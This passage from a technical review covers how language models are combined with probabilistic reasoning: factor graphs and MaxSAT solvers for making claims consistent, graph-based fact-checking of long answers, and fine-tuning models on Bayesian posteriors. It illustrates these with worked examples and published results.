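GPT-5.4 was more accurate with the explicit calculation in every row, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also improved overall on both markets. Adding the factors to the base probability helped in every setting, so the gain did not come only from the quantitative models. But on Polymarket the improvement was largest for cryptocurrency and close to zero for sports, where all three forecasts were slightly worse than always answering 50%.

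## Choosing and weighing factual claims with a graph of their relations

BIRD and AuditForecast each estimate the probability of a single outcome, but a language model's answers usually contain many claims, which can support or contradict one another. In a factor graph of these claims, each claim is a true-or-false variable, scored by the language model's confidence in it. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, scores each pair of claims.

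### Two birthplaces for one painter

Suppose a language model, asked about each claim separately, gives a probability of 0.6 to "the painter was born in Lyon" and 0.7 to "the painter was born in Paris". An entailment model gives a 90% probability that these claims contradict each other, so the graph multiplies the score by 0.1 when both are labeled true.

| Claims accepted | Product | Probability |
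|---|---|---|
| Only Paris | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 45% |
| Only Lyon | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 29% |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 19% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042 | 7% |

The system can use the graph to find the best assignment, meaning the most probable row. Here it keeps Paris and rejects Lyon. It can also compute each claim's marginal probability by adding the probabilities of the rows in which the claim is true, which gives 0.52 for Paris and 0.36 for Lyon.

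Finding the best assignment is equivalent to a standard problem called weighted MaxSAT. Each statement or rule carries a penalty for breaking it, and a solver program looks for the true and false values with the smallest total penalty. Taking logarithms turns the products in the table into sums of these penalties. The penalty is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 for rejecting Lyon, ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 for rejecting Paris, and ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 for accepting both, so the best choice is to reject Lyon. Solvers can often handle hundreds of claims quickly, while exact marginals require a sum over every combination.

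However, the best assignment only marks each claim true or false, without a probability, and it can disagree with the marginals. If we add a third claim, "the painter was born in Nice", with a probability of 0.65 and the same penalty for each contradictory pair, the best assignment is still Paris alone, but its probability is now only 30%, and the marginal for Paris is 40%. The solver therefore accepts the Paris claim even though it is more likely false than true under the same graph. That is acceptable if a question needs one answer, but not if a reader wants to know how much to trust that answer.

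### Repairing a model's answers with rules

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, added a MaxSAT solver to Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked Macaw thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and stored each answer with its confidence. They also supplied 2,612 rules, mostly from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of everyday facts. Some rules are implications (if X is a dog, X has a tail) and others are exclusions (a bird is not a fish).

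Suppose that Macaw assigns confidence 0.9 to the claim that a poodle is a dog and 0.6 to the claim that it has no tail, and that the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer carries a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second carries a penalty of 0.6. The solver therefore changes the second answer and concludes that a poodle has a tail.

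The researchers measured consistency as the share of rules that the system's answers obey, counting only rules whose condition the system accepts. Consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, and the F1 score for identifying true facts rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Macaw made the kind of errors that rules can catch. It recognized about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. When it called a pine both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with Macaw's other answers about pines.

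The test partly favored the solver, because the researchers labeled some facts by hand and derived the others using the same implications and exclusions that they gave to the solver. Part of the gain may therefore reflect agreement with the labeling method.

The solver could also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules based on these facts together outweighed a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. This is the same error as counting repeated medical tests as independent evidence. BeliefBank's penalties make the error worse because they are proportional to confidence rather than log-odds. Reversing two answers with confidence 0.5 adds a larger penalty than reversing one with confidence 0.9. With log-odds, reversing an answer at 0.5 would add no penalty.

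### Replacing hand-written rules with an entailment model

People can't write rules for every subject, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses an entailment model to find the relations. Its system, ConCoRD, scores a set of answers by multiplying together a factor of p / (1 − p) for each accepted answer, where p is the language model's probability for that answer, and a factor of 1 minus the entailment model's confidence for each relation the answers violate. These are the scores in the painter example, apart from a constant.

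In one of their examples, a model's most likely answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The entailment model detects a contradiction between the two answers, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice.

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's consistency from 83.5% to 92.0% and its F1 score from 83.1 to 91.4. When the researchers replaced the detected relations with BeliefBank's hand-collected rules, consistency rose to 93.4% but F1 fell to 86.2. They suggest that detecting relations and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than applying fixed rules rigidly.

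ConCoRD gained much less on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, even though it was given a sentence from the correct source document. The system treated this sentence as certainly true, and its solver chose among the language model's four most likely answers. For the largest model, the F1 score rose from 0.332 to 0.351, about a fifth of the possible gain, since always choosing the best of the four answers would have scored 0.423. In one success, a sentence about the 1901 federation changed the answer for Australia's first capital from Canberra to Melbourne.

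### Asking the model to argue both sides

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) also uses GPT-3 to generate the related claims. Given a statement such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", the system prompts GPT-3 to explain why it is true and then why it is false. It treats each explanation as a new statement, which is stable if GPT-3 judges it true and its negation false, or the reverse. If the new statement is unstable, the system prompts for explanations of it in the same way. It drops branches that never reach a stable statement.

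The weight of a stable statement E depends on how differently GPT-3 treats the two versions:

weight = [P(true | E) − P(true | not E)] / [P(true | E) + P(true | not E)]

If GPT-3 gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation, the statement's weight is 0.8. An entailment model then finds implications and contradictions among all the explanations, and a MaxSAT solver selects which ones to accept.

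The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the development sets of three tests, where guessing would score about 50. Majority voting used 20 chains of thought.

| Test | Direct answer | Majority voting | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 (common sense) | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK (facts about people, places and things) | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

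When the system estimated the relations between explanations from GPT-3's own probabilities instead of using the entailment model, its score on Com2Sense fell from 72.5 to 65.6. Giving every relation a weight of 1 worked better than weighting relations by the entailment model's probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were a poor guide to which relations to trust.

### Consistency without more truth

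People supplied the rules in *BeliefBank*, but in REFLEX, the system presented in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes them. For each possible answer to a question, the model generates statements that would imply it, then statements that would imply those, and so on. It also judges every statement, its negation and every rule. The resulting graph has more than 350 statements per question on average, and a MaxSAT solver makes it as consistent as possible.

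In the main example, the model accepted that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and was more confident about spiders. But it also accepted that spiders do not give live birth. The solver removed this contradiction by rejecting the false claim that spiders give live birth, which left the giraffe as the answer.

Across whole tests, however, such repairs hardly changed the number of correct answers:

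| Test | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

A contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong, but not which one. The solver rejects the side with less weight, so accuracy improves only if the model tends to be less confident in its false claims than in its true ones. If it is more confident in the false claim half the time, the repairs remove every contradiction without changing accuracy.

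In one such failure, the question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the correct answer was mountain glaciers. The model had correctly rejected river deltas, but it assigned very high confidence to two false claims, that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver changed the correct answer to match them. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and roughly another 30% involved a missing rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because nothing in the graph stated that one lung is enough.

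The source of the relations probably explains much of the difference between REFLEX and BeliefBank. People wrote BeliefBank's rules, so the rules added knowledge that Macaw had failed to apply. ConCoRD's relations came from a separate model trained to compare sentences. REFLEX got its claims, confidences and rules from one language model, so a false belief could come with false reasons to support it. Maieutic prompting also took its explanations from a single model and still gained a great deal, but GPT-3's direct answers were only slightly better than guessing and left much of its knowledge unused.

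A system can also become more consistent by rejecting claims. A rule about dogs doesn't apply to an animal that the system has not accepted as a dog, so a system that rejects every claim breaks no implications. Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction to BeliefBank to discourage this. Accuracy can also improve without consistency. When they put three randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant into Macaw's prompt, F1 rose from 69.3 to 77.8, but consistency stayed at about 72%.

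Some researchers try to train consistency into the language model instead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 survey, describes LoCo-LMs, which are rewarded in training for probabilities that obey given logical rules. *Position* (2026) proposes a general training objective of this kind. One of its options moves the model's distribution to the closest one that satisfies the constraints, much as Soru would repair the scores for the cup and the container. A model trained this way could still give probabilities that are consistent with each other but wrong.

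### Weighing retrieved passages

Passages from outside the language model are a better defense against shared errors. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, use them to check a long answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. A search retrieves passages for each claim from Wikipedia or Google.
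4. A relation model, here a language model acting as the entailment model, compares claims with passages, and an inference algorithm computes the probability of each claim.

The graph has a variable for each claim, with a prior of 0.5, and one for each passage, with a prior of 0.99 if the source is reliable. If a passage supports a claim with probability p, the factor is 1 − p when the passage is true and the claim is false, and p in the other three cases. If the passage contradicts the claim, the factor is 1 − p when both are true, and p otherwise. A false passage therefore has no effect on the claim.

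In one example, a passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Summing over whether each passage is true gives these factors:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| Contradicting passage | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
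| Product | 0.0864 | 0.1854 |

The claim has a probability of 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854), or 0.32. The researchers then add a third passage that contradicts the second one and has no bearing on the claim itself. This makes the second passage less credible and raises the probability of the claim to 0.59. The result depends heavily on the strength of the new link. At a strength of 0.9, the same calculation gives only 0.41.

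The systems in the first group had to choose between claims, so they looked for the best assignment. FactReasoner instead estimates the marginal probability of each claim and counts a claim as supported if that probability is above 50%. An average biography in its test has 31 claims and up to 93 passages (three per claim), so an exact sum over every combination of true and false values could have 2¹²⁴ terms. FactReasoner therefore uses weighted mini-buckets, an approximate algorithm that removes variables one at a time and splits any step that would involve too many.

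### What FactReasoner gained

The main test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. People had marked each claim as supported or not, and on average 62% were supported. The test compared FactReasoner with FactScore, FactVerify and VeriScore, which show a language model the passages retrieved for a claim and ask it to judge the claim. All the systems in the table used Llama 3.1 70B to judge the evidence. F1 measures how well a system identifies the supported claims, and the error is the average gap between the estimated and true share of supported claims in a biography.

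| System | F1, Wikipedia | Error, Wikipedia | F1, Google | Error, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| FactVerify | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| The same, with links between passages | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

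With Wikipedia passages, FactReasoner was clearly better than FactScore and FactVerify, but only when it compared each claim with every passage. When it used just the passages retrieved for each claim, it did no better than they did. A passage found for one claim often supports another, so much of the gain probably came from using more evidence and not from the probabilities. A fairer test would also give the other systems all the passages. Links between passages added nothing, because most of them just connected equivalent passages.

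With Google passages, the gain nearly disappeared. FactReasoner estimated that 77% of the claims were supported, but the true figure was 62%. Marinescu and colleagues think noisier web pages led the relation model to predict support where there was none.

They also tested the systems on four sets of questions for which nobody had labeled the claims, so the results show how many claims each system accepted but not which system was right. On answers to questions from AskHistorians, a history forum, FactReasoner with Llama accepted 45% of the claims with Wikipedia passages and 76% with Google passages. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model that judged the claims directly, accepted 43% and 69%.

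One of the paper's measures averages −P log P over an answer's claims, where P is the probability that a claim is true. The paper treats values near zero as a sign of a truthful answer and gives an infinite value for an answer whose claims are all certainly false. But −P log P approaches zero as P approaches zero, so such an answer would get the best possible score.

### How errors enter the graph

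The graph uses the relation model's judgments as evidence, so the accuracy of its conclusions depends on the accuracy of those judgments. Marinescu and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with a small, specialized entailment model in place of Llama. Comparing each claim with all the passages then lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53, whereas with Llama it had raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.83. The average number of claims per biography that the system rated as contradicted rose from 5 to 16.

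Comparing a claim with more passages creates more chances for error. Suppose a relation model wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of unrelated pairs. A claim compared with 3 passages then has a 6% chance of at least one false contradiction, and a claim compared with 93 has an 85% chance. Passages that support the claim can outweigh a false contradiction, but only if the search has found them.

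Overconfidence in the entailment model also distorts the result. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (January 2026) reports that when an entailment model was more than 99% confident, it was right 98.5% of the time on the general claims in FEVER but only 90.1% of the time on the scientific claims in SciFact-Open. FactReasoner would count such a judgment as evidence of nearly 50 to 1 after allowing for doubt about the passage, while an accuracy of 90% justifies about 9 to 1.

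Copied errors are another problem. In the example with one supporting and one contradicting passage, a second supporting passage of the same strength would raise the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.64. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but two websites can repeat the same mistake in different words. Linking the two passages as equivalent doesn't help, because the link makes each of them more credible.

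Retrieval can fail in ways that the graph doesn't represent. A search for the painter might return an accurate page about someone else with the same name. The graph has a variable for whether the page is true but none for whether it is about the right person. Searching more widely doesn't always help. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court law, GPT-4o scored lower on all three measures when it could search the web, although its verdicts were about as accurate.

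Splitting an answer into claims seems to be less of a problem in itself. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from longer answers, and only one misstated the original. Whether splitting improves the final verdict is less clear. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting compound claims before an entailment check raised accuracy on all five of its tests. The gain was 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims are already simple, and 25.8 points on dense scientific claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that earlier studies conflict, and hypothesizes that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each part and the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

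### Rewriting an answer from the graph

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner's output to correct answers. It labels a claim false if its probability is below 50% and unverified if it is exactly 50%. It gives a language model the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages linked to the false ones, and prompts it to write a corrected version. It then checks the new version and repeats the process until enough claims are supported or the score stops rising.

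To test FactCorrector, the researchers built VELI5, a collection of 17,522 explanations. Half came from a forum where people ask for simple answers, and half were deliberately wrong answers from a language model. They compared FactCorrector with CRITIC and RAC, two earlier methods that also consult outside evidence, and with two plain prompts. One of these, the "own knowledge" prompt, asks the language model to correct the answer from memory. The table gives the share of supported claims in 200 of these answers.

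| Language model | Before | Own knowledge | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector's average gain was 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the plain prompt and 0.16 for RAC. It gained almost nothing on AskHistorians, where most claims were already supported. With gpt-oss-120b, FactCorrector did worse than RAC on AskHistorians and the biographies, and worse than a plain prompt with retrieved passages on the biographies.

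FactReasoner both selected the claims to change and produced these scores, so a claim that it wrongly accepts counts as correct in both steps. The system can also raise its score by deleting claims. An answer with three supported claims out of five scores 60%, and removing the other two raises the score to 100% without adding any information.

Two checks did not depend on FactReasoner's scores. In one, the researchers gave the system 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages, where the right response was to change nothing. Another language model judged that the meaning had survived in 87% of cases with Mixtral and 78% with Granite, but in only 60% with Llama, compared with 77% for RAC with Llama.

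In the other check, people reviewed 30 corrected answers, which had averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones before correction. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it preserved only 60.9% of the right ones and lost 27.7%. The average answer therefore had about 1.6 errors corrected and 1.2 correct claims lost. Losing a correct claim does less harm than stating a false one, but a score based on the share of supported claims does not show the loss.

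### Direct checking by a language model

Current language models can judge a claim against evidence without a graph or a separate entailment model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares three of them, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with an entailment model on scientific claims. When a language model and the entailment model disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the entailment model in 12% to 14%. In most disagreements, the entailment model gave a definite verdict where the language model answered that there was not enough evidence.

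The entailment model was still right about 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, 168 that Llama got wrong and 153 that Mistral got wrong. But a cautious way of combining it with Qwen3 corrected only 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts and overrode 133 of its right ones. A factor graph could avoid this by weighting each checker by its reliability. In these disagreements, the language model was right about six times as often as the entailment model.

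An entailment model is more useful for reducing calls to a language model than for improving accuracy. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, the entailment model judged the claims it was very confident about, and a language model judged the rest. This cut calls to the language model on FEVER by about 40%. The combined score was 0.940, compared with 0.933 for the language model alone, a difference of about five of the 659 claims. FactReasoner instead increases the number of calls. For an average biography, comparing 31 claims with up to 93 passages can take 2,883 calls, while asking for one verdict per claim takes 31.

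Direct checking has weaknesses too. *When Verification Fails* (2026) shows that a model can pass existing tests by checking only the most prominent condition in a claim. Such a model could accept the claim that a drug reduced deaths among women over 60 because the drug reduced deaths, even if the trial included only men. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to answers and tested whether the scores from different checking methods fell accordingly. Asking a language model for a verdict generally tracked the errors less well than the other methods, which included combining a language model with an entailment model. However, the results shown for these two approaches come from small Gemma 3 models of different sizes.

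Some newer systems use a graph before the language model writes its answer instead of afterwards. *ArbGraph* (2026) splits the retrieved documents into claims, links those that support or contradict one another, and repeatedly lowers the credibility of the weaker side in each conflict. The model then writes its answer from the claims that remain credible.

None of these studies compares a graph like FactReasoner's with a current reasoning model that is given all the passages at once. Such a model could detect that two pages copied the same mistake or that a page is about a different person, but the graph has no variable for either.

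## Training a language model on the answers of a probabilistic model

FactReasoner, BIRD and the program-writing systems use their probabilistic model every time they answer a question. The remaining approach uses the probabilistic model only during training, to supply answers that the language model learns to reproduce.

In *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, Wu and Goodman (2022) used a related idea to speed up inference. They ran many probabilistic programs, hid some of the resulting values, and trained a single neural network to fill them in. The network could then estimate a program's latent variables without a slow search for each new question. Its input included the program, whereas the newer methods give the language model only a description in ordinary language.

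### Imitating a Bayesian travel assistant

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task for which exact inference is easy. An assistant helps a simulated user choose flights over five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user preferred.

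Each user has a hidden weight for each of the four features, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always picks the flight with the highest score:

score = Σ_k weight_k × feature_k

A weight of −1 on price, for example, means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything. The Bayesian assistant starts by giving each of them the same probability. After every round, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight with the best score.

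Suppose there are only three possible users. The first wants low prices, the second short flights and the third few stops. In the first round, the user picks the cheapest and shortest flight, which has the most stops. This rules out the third user and leaves the other two at 50% each, so the average weights are −0.5 for both price and duration. The next round includes a cheap, slow flight (price 0.1, duration 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1) and a fast, expensive one (0.6 and 0.2). Their scores are −0.45 and −0.40, so the assistant recommends the fast one. If the user then picks the cheap one, the recommendation was wrong but still reasonable given the evidence.

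After five rounds, the assistant matched the user's choice on new sets of flights 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, and did not improve with thirty rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, and people who played the assistant reached 47%. Both language models date from 2024, and Potash's results suggest that current ones would do better.

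Accuracy above 81% is possible in principle, because the assistant recommends the flight with the best average score, not the one the user is most likely to pick. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the user mildly prefers cheap flights (a weight of −0.5) and a 40% chance that they strongly prefer expensive ones (+1), the average weight is +0.1. The assistant therefore recommends the expensive flight and is right only 40% of the time.

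### Educated guesses or correct answers

Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each user, 6,240 in all, and trained three small models on two versions of them. One version contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The other contained the recommendations of an "oracle" that always matched the user's choice. Training took about an hour per model. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. None of the models was trained on hotel or shopping conversations.

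| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
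| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

A teacher that makes mistakes works better than one that is always right, probably in part because its answers vary less at random. In the example with two remaining users, nothing in the conversation shows whether the user wants the cheap flight or the fast one, so the correct answer is one flight in half of such conversations and the other flight in the rest. A model that trains on enough of them should learn the right posterior, which is 50% for each flight, but each conversation gives it only one random draw. The assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence, so it is the same every time. The reduced variation may not explain all of the advantage, because Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding more conversations.

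They also ruled out the explanation that mistakes of any kind prevent a model from memorizing its training data. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%.

The transfer to web shopping matters most in practice. The products were real and users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL, so it would be difficult to list every possible preference in advance. Gemma scored 73% after training only on flights, compared with 84% after training on shopping. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, who co-wrote the paper, conclude in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". That goes further than the evidence, since all three tasks require the model to infer a user's preferences from a series of choices.

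### Real users and lost knowledge

The flight task leaves out world knowledge on purpose. Its simulated users are as likely to want expensive flights with two stops as cheap direct ones. To test the models on more realistic preferences, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights.

The untrained models now did well from the start, because they had learned from text that most people want cheap flights. But they did not improve over the rounds. When the researchers scored the recommendations against people's stated preferences, untrained Gemma was best at the beginning and the Bayesian-trained version was best at the end. Training on imaginary users with evenly spread preferences apparently taught Gemma to learn from evidence but made it lose some of its knowledge about people.

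People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, and on these choices the language models trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant outperformed it. The assistant assumes that users never choose against their preferences, so one careless choice can permanently rule out a user's true preferences. An assistant that allowed for occasional mistakes would not rule them out. The result shows that the assistant's assumption was wrong for real people and that the trained models were less rigid.

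### Generating practice problems with programs

A hand-built assistant covers one kind of problem. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaces it with a different probabilistic program for each practice problem. The method, Program-based Posterior Training, adapts the Model Synthesis Architecture, but runs the programs only to create training data:

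1. A language model invents a scenario with a few observed results and four questions. The prompt specifies a pattern, such as a player who wins all but one match while changing partners.
2. As in the original architecture, the language model lists the latent variables and writes a program, here in Pyro, a probabilistic programming language based on Python. Running the program gives a posterior distribution for each question.
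3. A smaller model trains on the text of the scenario and question, with the posterior as the target. It never sees the program.

The researchers produced 14,912 scenarios with 59,633 questions, divided almost equally among sports, healthcare and a general category that includes watchmaking contests. In one healthcare scenario, the patient Taylor is in the group of seven that responds better in each of three episodes. The question is where Taylor would rank among 100 random patients for regulating blood sugar. The program's average answer is 68, only moderately above the middle, because a group's success is only weak evidence about any one of its seven members.

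### Soft labels

Ordinary training material has one right answer per question. A soft label is a probability distribution over the possible answers. Here the answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the researchers divide the posterior into bins and assign each bin's probability to the matching number. The training loss for a question is

loss = −Σ_k p_k × log p̂_k

where p_k is the posterior probability of number k and p̂_k is the probability that the language model gives to writing it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical.

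Suppose a posterior gives 20% to the answer 60, 50% to 70 and 30% to 80. A language model with the same probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of 1.03, using natural logarithms. An overconfident model that gives 80% to 70 and 10% to each of the others has a loss of 1.26, so training pushes it to spread its probability more widely. A conventional label would be the average, 71, and training on it would push the model towards certainty in a number to which the posterior gives no probability.

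The researchers tested this by training Llama 3 8B on the same data with only the average as its target. On five general multiple-choice tests, this version scored slightly lower than the original model, while the version trained on soft labels scored higher on all five.

They also tried generating data with less computation by running each program forward to simulate a complete situation and using the simulated outcome as the answer, instead of conditioning the program on the evidence. This produces hundreds of times more examples, but each answer is a single random draw, like the correct answers in the flight task. The model trained this way was less accurate on six of seven multiple-choice sets (the five general tests and two versions of the flight task), but better calibrated on five of them. A model can therefore also learn uncertainty from a large number of single outcomes.

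### References written by a language model

The researchers held back some of the patterns of results from training to use as tests. The trained models gave answers substantially closer to the programs' than Llama did without this training, both on the held-back patterns and, when trained only on sports, on healthcare scenarios. Training on all three subjects helped further.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on these problems than Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, did without this training, even when the researchers averaged 100 of Gemini's answers to each question. This may not show a weakness in Gemini, because a language model wrote the programs and the test measures agreement with that model's assumptions, which may be wrong.

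Some of the answers printed in the paper look wrong. In one scenario, Tariq and Leo win two pickleball doubles matches on a hot day, then narrowly lose a third to Sarah and Maya in a howling wind. The program gives a probability of 0 that Tariq and Leo would comfortably win a rematch on a calm, cool morning. It also puts Leo's fatigue during the lost match at 23 out of 100, although a coach says Leo was already dragging his feet at noon. A model that gave the rematch a sensible 35% would be 35 points away from the program's answer. Such errors may be less common in most of the other scenarios, which follow a stricter format.

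The error measure also favors cautious answers. If the reference answers to two questions are 30 and 70, a model that answers 50 to both is off by 20 points each time. A model that answers 5 and 95 is off by 25, even though both answers are on the correct side of 50. Llama may have beaten Gemini partly by giving answers closer to 50.

The researchers checked that their sports programs gave answers similar to those of the programs Wong and colleagues had published for the same scenarios. That confirms the translation into Pyro, but language models following similar prompts wrote both sets of programs. The researchers acknowledge that the training data is only as good as the programs and recommend more human auditing.

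### Tests that do not depend on the programs

Comparing the models with human judgments avoids this circularity. On the held-out sports scenarios, the R² between Llama's average answers and people's rose from 0.509 before training to 0.775 after. Wong and colleagues' run-time hybrid scored 0.769, so the trained model matched people about as well without writing a program. As in the earlier studies, though, the questions had no correct answers.

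The external benchmarks have correct answers that did not come from a program. Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3 on OpenEstimate, which asks for real statistics. This is the most direct evidence that the training improved estimates about the world. The training data did not contain these statistics, so the model probably became better at expressing information it had already learned.

The table shows the results for Llama on the five general tests. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant of 2, for example, changes odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most probable, and choosing the constant requires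 a set of questions with known answers.

| Test | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Gap, untrained | Gap, trained | Gap, untrained and scaled | Gap, trained and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 60.0 | 61.2 | 28.1 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.2 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.6 | 66.8 | 19.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
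| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.6 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 54.5 | 58.1 | 28.9 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 8.0 |

Training more than halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on four of the five tests and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But scaling the model's confidence, which needs no retraining, gave a smaller gap than training did on three of the five. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from the model becoming less confident overall, rather than from better reasoning about each question. Training and scaling together did better than scaling alone on four tests, by 1 to 5 points.

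On the seventh benchmark, Qiu and colleagues' flight task, the training raised Llama's score only from 37.8% to 39.3%. The same model reached 75% when it trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers. Training on thousands of posteriors about athletes and patients did not give Llama a general ability to update on evidence, even though the flight task also requires inferring hidden traits from a few results.

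### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

A model that imitates Bayesian reasoning can have the wrong beliefs about the user, or it can have the right beliefs and still choose the wrong flight. Qiu and colleagues found signs of the second problem. When they gave untrained Gemma the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in words, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

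In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined where the same trained models fall short. They focused on Gemma and compared its recommendations with the Bayesian assistant's instead of the user's choices. The version trained on the assistant's answers agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. When the first version disagreed with the assistant, it usually favored the assistant's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the assistant's last choice.

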